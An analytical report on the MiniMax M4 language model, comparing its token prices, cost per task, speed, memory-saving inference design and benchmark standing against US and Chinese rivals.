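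In its longest test, 爱范儿 had M4 build a component for a ticket-selling website that shows buyers the view from any seat in a stadium. One copy of M4 wrote the code at very high effort, while a second, at medium effort, advised it and looked for faults. In an hour and a half they produced more than 7,000 lines of code and a stadium with nearly 50,000 seats. M4 found and fixed on its own a fault that made the front rows block the camera in some seats. An unnamed Chinese model of similar size took three and a half hours with the same prompts, but 爱范儿 doesn't say whether its stadium was better or worse.

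## What M4's results cost in money, tokens and time

M4 costs much less per token than its main rivals, but it uses so many tokens that the saving per task is smaller. IT之家 reports that M4 matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 47 on the Intelligence Index at about half the cost per task ($1.74 against $3.68). At least one US model, GPT-6.2 Sol, very probably scores higher than M4 for less money.

### Prices per token

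MiniMax charges separately for input, cached input and output. Cached input is text the model processed in an earlier request. Cached input costs far less because the provider reuses the stored results.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M4 | $0.80 | $0.05 | $3.10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
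| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |

The Kimi prices come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the GPT prices from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Opus prices from Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic also charges $5 per million tokens for writing to the cache.

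M4's price advantage over Astra grows with very long inputs. According to TrustList, MiniMax charges the same rates across the whole context window. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* says OpenAI doubles the input price for any request above 272,000 tokens. Reading 300,000 new tokens in one request therefore costs $0.24 with M4 and $4.80 with Astra, or 20 times as much, compared with 10 times for shorter requests.

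### From price per token to cost per task

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, and models differ widely in how many tokens they need. GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times the token prices of GPT-5.6 Sol but cost about the same on coding tasks because it used a third as many tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

M4's high token use offsets part of the savings from its low token prices. It wrote 143 million output tokens during the index run, twice the median of 71.1 million for comparable models. Artificial Analysis ranks it 85th of 98 models for brevity and 38th for cost per task, although its token prices are less than half the median.

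Every type of token costs at least 2.5 times as much from Kimi as from M4. If the two models had used the same number of each type, M4 would have cost at most $1.47 per task. It actually cost $1.74, so here too, either M4 used at least 18% more tokens than Kimi or less of its input came from the cache. This assumes that Moonshot hasn't changed Kimi's prices since October.

### The bill for the index run

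Output is the most expensive type of token, but M4 read almost 100 tokens for each one it wrote.

| Part of the run | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 143 million | $3.10 | $443 |
| Input, if all cached | 13.9 billion | $0.05 | $695 |
| Input, if none cached | 13.9 billion | $0.80 | $11,120 |

The whole run therefore cost between about $1,100 and $11,600, depending on how much of the input came from the cache. The true figure must be above the minimum, because the model has to process every piece of text once before it can be reused. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test based on long coding sessions in which more than 95% of the input comes from the cache. At 95%, M4's input would cost $1,216 and the whole run $1,660. The 5% of input that missed the cache would account for $556 of that, more than all the output would cost.

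The $1.74 average suggests that most of M4's input came from the cache. Four long agentic benchmarks make up 55% of the index's weight and include 895 attempts in total. If nearly all the input went to those attempts, each used about 15.5 million input tokens, which would cost about $12 without a cache. Those attempts alone would bring the weighted average to almost $7 per task.

The $1.74 average is weighted like the index, so multiplying it by the number of tasks doesn't give the total bill. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 short questions and AA-Briefcase has 91 long projects, but each benchmark counts for 15%, so the average mainly reflects the long tasks.

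### Why long agentic tasks read so much

The model stores nothing between requests, so at every step the harness sends it the full history of the job, including the model's earlier output and the results from its tools.

Suppose a job takes 100 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens, half written by M4 and half returned by its tools. M4 reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, for a total of 5.05 million. It writes 50,000, about 1% of what it reads, which is close to the ratio in the index run.

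| | Without a cache | With a cache |
|---|---|---|
| New input (100,000 tokens) | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| Repeated input (4.95 million) | $3.96 | $0.25 |
| Output (50,000) | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| Total | $4.20 | $0.48 |

If the job takes 200 steps instead, M4 processes four times as much input and the cost with a cache triples to about $1.47. Repeated input then makes up two-thirds of the cost. For long jobs, the price of cached input can matter more than the output price that companies usually advertise. An early mistake also adds to the cost of every later step, because the model rereads the text it produced while off course. A harness that summarises old material can save a lot of money, as long as it doesn't keep changing the start of the text, because the model usually has to reprocess everything after a change.

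### Cost per task against US models

Artificial Analysis measured several US models on the 4.3 series of the index in September. Kimi is useful here because it has figures for both that series and the current version.

| Model, at its highest measured effort | Index 4.3 series | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.72 | |
| MiniMax M4 | | $1.74 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.11 | $3.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $3.26 | |
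| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5.98 | |

The GPT figures are from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), and the Opus figure is from its *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*.

Kimi's cost rose by about three-quarters between the two versions, probably because version 5 added two benchmarks of long agentic tasks, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science. If Opus 5.5's cost rose by the same proportion, it would now be about $10 per task, or six times M4's. This estimate is rough because the new tasks won't raise every model's cost equally.

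GPT-6.2 Sol is much harder for M4 to beat on value. It scored 57 on version 5, ten points above M4, at about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's cost per task. Sol would cost as much as M4 only if Astra cost $11.60 per task, more than three and a half times its September figure. If Astra's cost rose as Kimi's did, Sol would cost about 85 cents per task, half as much as M4. Sol's tokens cost at least twice as much as M4's, so at 85 cents it must use far fewer of them.

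M4 is therefore cheap for an open model, if MiniMax publishes the weights, but it probably isn't the cheapest way to get a score of 47. In November, before M4's release, Artificial Analysis found that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models that no other model outscored at the same or lower cost. Chinese models aren't always cheap to run. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July, Kimi K3 cost more than Claude Opus 4.8 on long office projects and took nearly an hour for each.

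### Speed

M4 generates 146 tokens per second, almost twice the 77 that Artificial Analysis measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. But it uses so many tokens that it takes 16.9 minutes per index task, longer than the median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models. Its token use cancels out its cost advantage in the same way.

A user waits about 57 seconds for the first word of an answer, long enough for M4 to write around 8,000 tokens of reasoning. 有机大橘子 complained that a web page usually took ten minutes or more, and blamed M4's heavy thinking. In ten minutes of continuous writing, M4 produces about 88,000 tokens, which cost 27 cents, so the wait is a bigger drawback than the price for small jobs like this. Lower effort should shorten the wait but would probably reduce quality somewhat.

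One user's test illustrates the trade-off between money and time. 智东西 reports that the X user @NinjaCodex asked M4 and GPT-6.2 Astra to make a beach volleyball game in pixel-art style:

| | M4 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 89 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Cost | $1.97 | $12.28 |

Astra cost 6.2 times as much as M4, although OpenAI charges at least eight times as much for each type of token, so Astra must have used fewer tokens or made better use of the cache. M4 saved $10.31 but took 38 minutes longer, a saving of about $16 per extra hour. That is worthwhile for a job that runs overnight, but not for a programmer who has to wait for the result.

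This was a single game with one reported run per model, and a second run could easily take a different number of steps. 智东西 doesn't say which game was better or what effort settings the user chose. The result fits the wider pattern of M4 being cheap but slow, though the sixfold difference may not hold for other jobs.

### How M4 reduces the cost of memory

A job with 400,000 tokens of history puts 400,000 entries in the KV cache of every attention layer. A conventional system keeps them all in HBM, the chip's fast, expensive memory, so a few long jobs can fill it.

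M4's attention method, MSA2, shrinks the cache partly by making the attention heads, which search the earlier text in parallel, share stored data instead of each keeping a copy. A small index selects which blocks of that text M4 reads in detail. If it selected 40 of 4,000 blocks, M4 would read 1% of the text this way. The risk is that the index misses a block M4 needs.

MFlashKV moves most of the cache to solid-state drives (SSDs) and keeps only the index and the most-used blocks in HBM. SSDs are far slower than HBM, so the system predicts which blocks a layer will need and fetches them while the previous layer is still running. According to MiniMax, this hides the delay completely.

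The potential saving is large because HBM costs about $220 per gigabyte and SSD storage about $1.25, according to 快科技's *仅0.6%成本绕过HBM卡脖子 国产大模型MiniMax开源MFlashKV优化技术* (2026). 快科技 reports that MiniMax measured the SSD system at 99.3% of the throughput of an HBM-only system. The extra capacity can also raise M4's output by 39%, presumably because each chip can handle more jobs at once. These are MiniMax's own measurements, but MFlashKV is open source, so others can test it.

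Cheap storage probably also helps MiniMax charge only $0.05 for cached input. To offer that discount, a provider has to store a customer's cache between steps, which might be minutes apart when a programming job pauses to run tests.

### The throughput chart

MiniMax's launch post includes a chart of M4 running on Huawei's 950DT chip. The company says M4 on this chip has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, even though the 950DT has half the HBM and 13% of the computing power. Throughput here means the number of tokens a chip generates per second for all its users combined. Serving more users at once raises throughput but slows the output for each user, so MiniMax compares the systems at the same speed of 100 tokens per second per user.

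At that speed, M4 produces 1,589 tokens per second per chip, enough for about 16 users. Kimi's figure must therefore be about 530, enough for about five. Memory often limits token generation more than computing power does, and M4's design saves memory, so the result is less strange than it seems from the 13% alone.

The chart compares different models on different chips, so it can't show how much either the model or the chip contributes, or that Huawei's chip is better than Nvidia's. M4 might run even faster on a GB300, and Kimi might run very badly on a 950DT. Testing those two combinations would separate the effects.

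The two figures also come from different testers. *MiniMax 发布旗舰模型 M4* (文少, 2026) credits the whole comparison to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, but MiniMax's post cites SemiAnalysis only for the Kimi data. If MiniMax gave M4 shorter prompts or tuned its software more carefully, part of the threefold lead would come from that. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) describes the claim more modestly, as M4 matching rival models running on the GB300. Both descriptions could be right if other models run faster than Kimi on Nvidia's chip.

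Even an accurate threefold lead wouldn't make M4 three times cheaper to run. If M4 needs a fifth more tokens per task than Kimi, the lead in finished tasks falls to 2.5 times, and the cost also depends on the price of each chip and the electricity it uses. The chart does support the claim that MiniMax can serve a very large model at a useful speed on Chinese chips. SemiAnalysis could check the figure once the weights are available. Its *MiniMax M3.1 Flash Inference Benchmarks* already provides reproducible speed tests of an earlier MiniMax model.

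## How far M4 is from the best US and Chinese models

On the Intelligence Index, M4 is 18 points behind the best US model and level with the best Chinese one.

| Model | Maker | Total | Date of the score (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | By early December |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | 17 November |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | 17 November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 | 17 November |
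| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 | 17 November |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | 27 October |
| **MiniMax M4** | MiniMax | **47** | 5 December |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 47 | 5 December |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 43 | 16 November |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 32 | 27 October |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 | 27 October |

All these totals are on version 5 of the index. The top score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Qwen4-Max's score from TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and the October scores from Artificial Analysis' (2026) article introducing version 5. GPT-6.2 Astra's 62 is 5 points added to GPT-6 Astra's 57, because Artificial Analysis reported only the gain. The table includes GLM-5.3 because IT之家 gives a coding score but no total for its successor, GLM-5.4.

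Small updates within version 5 seem to have moved some scores by about a point. Kimi's score rose from 46 in October to 47 now, and Opus 5.5's rose from 58 to 59.

### The gap with the US models

M4 trails Anthropic's best model by 18 points, OpenAI's by 15 and Google's by 13. It is only 3 points behind Gemini 4 Argon, which Google opened to developers seven weeks before M4's launch. But by mid-November Google had a model that scored 10 points higher than Argon.

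Coding accounts for less than half of the 12-point overall gap between M4 and Opus 5.5, the model MiniMax itself uses for comparison. Based on the Opus scores Artificial Analysis published in October, M4 is 13 points behind on FrontierCode and 16 behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. Each test has a 15% weight, so together they contribute about 4 points to the gap. Terminal-Bench adds at most one more. The remaining 7 or so come from the six benchmarks of office work, physics, expert questions and factual knowledge, on which Opus 5.5 must average about 10 points more than M4. If M4.1 only caught up on the coding and terminal tests, it would still be well behind Opus 5.5 overall.

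M4 compares better with Anthropic's models once price is considered, but not with OpenAI's. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per index task, about 15 times as much as M4. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort for $10.04 per task, but only 35 at low effort for $0.98, so M4's 47 for $1.74 is a reasonable alternative to a middle setting. However, GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI has since replaced with a better model, scored 55 in October at $1.27 per task, 8 points more than M4 for about a quarter less money.

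### M4 against other Chinese models

M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are tied as the best Chinese models on the index, although 快科技 calls M4 the best. M4's 4-point lead over Qwen4-Max is about three times the standard error, so it is probably real. Its 15-point leads over GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are far too large to be due to chance, but GLM-5.3 is no longer Z.ai's newest model and V4.1 Flash is a small, cheap model.

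M4 and Kimi differ in science as well as coding. M4 scored 43% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 34% in October. M4's nine-point lead is worth 1.35 points on the index. Their index totals are equal, so Kimi must be slightly ahead on the six benchmarks outside coding and terminal work, probably by about two points on average. Kimi scored 45% on the physics test and 37% on the expert questions in HLE-Diamond.

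Kimi had already scored 46 by 27 October, 37 days before M4's launch, so MiniMax was at least five weeks behind Moonshot. M4 may not share first place for long. 有机大橘子 has heard that several other companies postponed their next models to January.

### Why M4 ranks both 12th and 41st

有机大橘子 ranks M4 12th on the index and says that all 11 models above it are closed. That is plausible. Six US models scored 50 or more in October, and four more have done so since (Fable 5.2, Carbon and the two GPT-6.2 models). Those ten would make up all but one of the models above M4, if the index still lists older versions such as GPT-6 Astra.

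Artificial Analysis ranks M4 41st out of 99 for the same score when it counts only models in M4's current price class, above $1 per million tokens. This rank is probably lower because the firm counts each effort setting as a separate entry. If 11 models each have three or four settings that score above 47, they could fill the 40 places above M4. The price limit can't explain the lower rank, because leaving out cheaper models can only move M4 up. The 12th-place rank is therefore a better guide to how many models beat M4.

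Publishing the weights would change M4's class and rank but not its score:

| | Now | With published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison class | Models above $1 per million tokens | Open models above 150 billion parameters |
| Median score in the class | 43 | 23 (late November) |
| M4's rank | 41st of 99 entries | Joint first with Kimi, if no other open model has passed them |
| M4's score | 47 | 47 |

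M4 would go from 4 to 24 points above the median. A 28% cut to both prices before MiniMax releases the weights would also move M4 into a cheaper class, because its blended price would fall from about $1.38 to below $1.

Testers also vary in how they label models whose weights are promised but unreleased. In October, Artificial Analysis called Kimi the top open model, noting that its weights weren't out yet, but it labels M4 proprietary. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a separate category that fits M4, "weights promised, not shipped".

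### From points to months

Some researchers convert score gaps into time, because a gap of 18 points is hard to picture. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high as a given open model. The lag is the number of days since then. Because the tests in the Intelligence Index change so often, Raschka uses the Progress Index, another Artificial Analysis scale, which is designed for comparisons over time.

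Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on that scale. Claude Fable 5.1 reached this level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. Fable 5.2 led with 368.

Raschka published these figures on the day M4 came out and didn't include M4, but the Intelligence Index still gives a minimum for its lag. GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on version 5 of the index, and Artificial Analysis published its first results for Astra on 3 September, 91 days before M4's launch. M4 was therefore at least three months behind the best closed models when it launched. If M4 also ties with Kimi on the Progress Index, its lag is 93 days.

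The estimate is sensitive to small differences in score, though, because the record for closed models rises in steps. Amazon's open model Ergo scores 323, just 14 points below Kimi, but its lag is 177 days because Claude Fable 5 had reached that level in June. If M4's Progress Index score turned out to be 323, its lag would be about six months instead of three.

M4's lag also depends on when MiniMax publishes its weights, because Raschka calculates an open model's lag at release using the day people can download it. If MiniMax published the weights on 31 December and M4 matched Kimi's score of 337, its lag would be 121 days, nearly twice Kimi's.

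Other general measures give slightly longer lags. Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. It uses its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and compares the average gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. By Mozilla's estimate, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag can be turned back into a difference in ability:

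2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best open model can handle an eight-hour task, the best closed model can handle one of about 14 hours.

These lags don't predict when M4's successors will reach 65, and they exclude models that US companies use internally but haven't released, as Raschka points out.

### Whether the index understates the gap

The size of the gap depends heavily on the tests. When Artificial Analysis updated its index from version 4.3 to version 5, the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The models were the same, but the tests are now harder and mostly private. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern, with open models 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones. The 40% of the index that is still public may therefore slightly overstate the abilities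 of open models, including M4.

**Cybersecurity** isn't one of the index's four categories, and open models seem to be further behind there. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) compares models on a version of Epoch AI's index built for cybersecurity. The best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts two older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

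A model half a year behind can still do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

Neither estimate measures M4. Its public version, with reduced cybersecurity abilities, would probably do worse than its general ability suggests.

**Professional work** shows some of the widest gaps. Surge AI, which made the index's GDP.pdf test, also runs harder tests. In its tax benchmark, models use client records to complete professional assignments, including finding problems the client overlooked. The benchmark has 50 assignments with a total of 1,789 files, and an attempt passes only if it earns at least 95% of the marks. Surge AI's *Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first at 10.8%, and Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max at 0%.

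The scores of zero make the models look weaker than they are, partly because a tax return that earned 90% of the marks would count as a failure, just like a blank page. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 0.4%, which is consistent with 250 attempts per model, or five at each assignment. With that many attempts, a model with a true success rate of 1% would still score zero about one time in 12. Both models are also a generation old, and on Surge AI's finance benchmark Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 17.0%, compared with 5.5% for Kimi K3.

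| Surge AI test | Best US model | GPT-6 Astra | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 10.8% | 4.8% | Hy4 Preview (Tencent), 1.6% |
| Healthcare administration | Claude Opus 5.5, 48.3% | 28.4% | Hy4 Preview, 6.4% |
| Finance | Claude Opus 5.5, 42.5% | 37.3% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 17.0% |
| Senior-level software engineering | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 50.6% | 31.1% | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max, 16.7% |
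| Spreadsheets | Gemini 4 Argon, 38.3% | 22.9% | GLM-5.3, 21.4% |

Most of these results probably date from before mid-November, because the tables include GPT-6.1 Sol but not GPT-6.2 Sol. The gap between US and Chinese models varies by test. On spreadsheets, GLM-5.3 nearly matched GPT-6 Astra. On the software test, Kimi K3.1 Pro was slightly ahead of Gemini 4 Argon (16.1%), although both were far behind the Claude models.

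As a rough check, the finance test puts Kimi's lag at about twice the three months on the Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 17.0%, just below the 18.3% of Claude Fable 5, which was available by 9 June according to Raschka's dates. A closed model had therefore passed Kimi's level almost six months before 3 December.

Surge AI lists no results for M4, so M4 could do better or worse than Kimi on its tests. A result on the finance benchmark would be especially useful, because one of MiniMax's own models graded two of M4's finance results at launch. Until such results exist, three months is best read as the low end of M4's lag, and six months or more is plausible for long professional work.

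### What MiniMax expects from M4.1

MiniMax doesn't expect its next release, M4.1, to catch up. Ryan Lee has promised only that the gap with Opus 5.5 will keep shrinking. He gave no target score or date for M4.1, but said the company had found a way to scale up reinforcement learning further. In 快科技's headline, MiniMax promises to come close to Opus 5.5, which is more than Lee promised.

快科技 guesses that M4.1 will score about 52 and arrive before the Chinese New Year, in early February 2027. That would cut the gap with Opus 5.5 from 12 points to 7, but Opus 5.5 would be more than four months old by then. The best US score has already risen 7 points since late October, from 58 to 65, while 快科技 expects M4.1 to gain only 5. MiniMax could keep Lee's promise about Opus 5.5 and still fall further behind Anthropic's best model.
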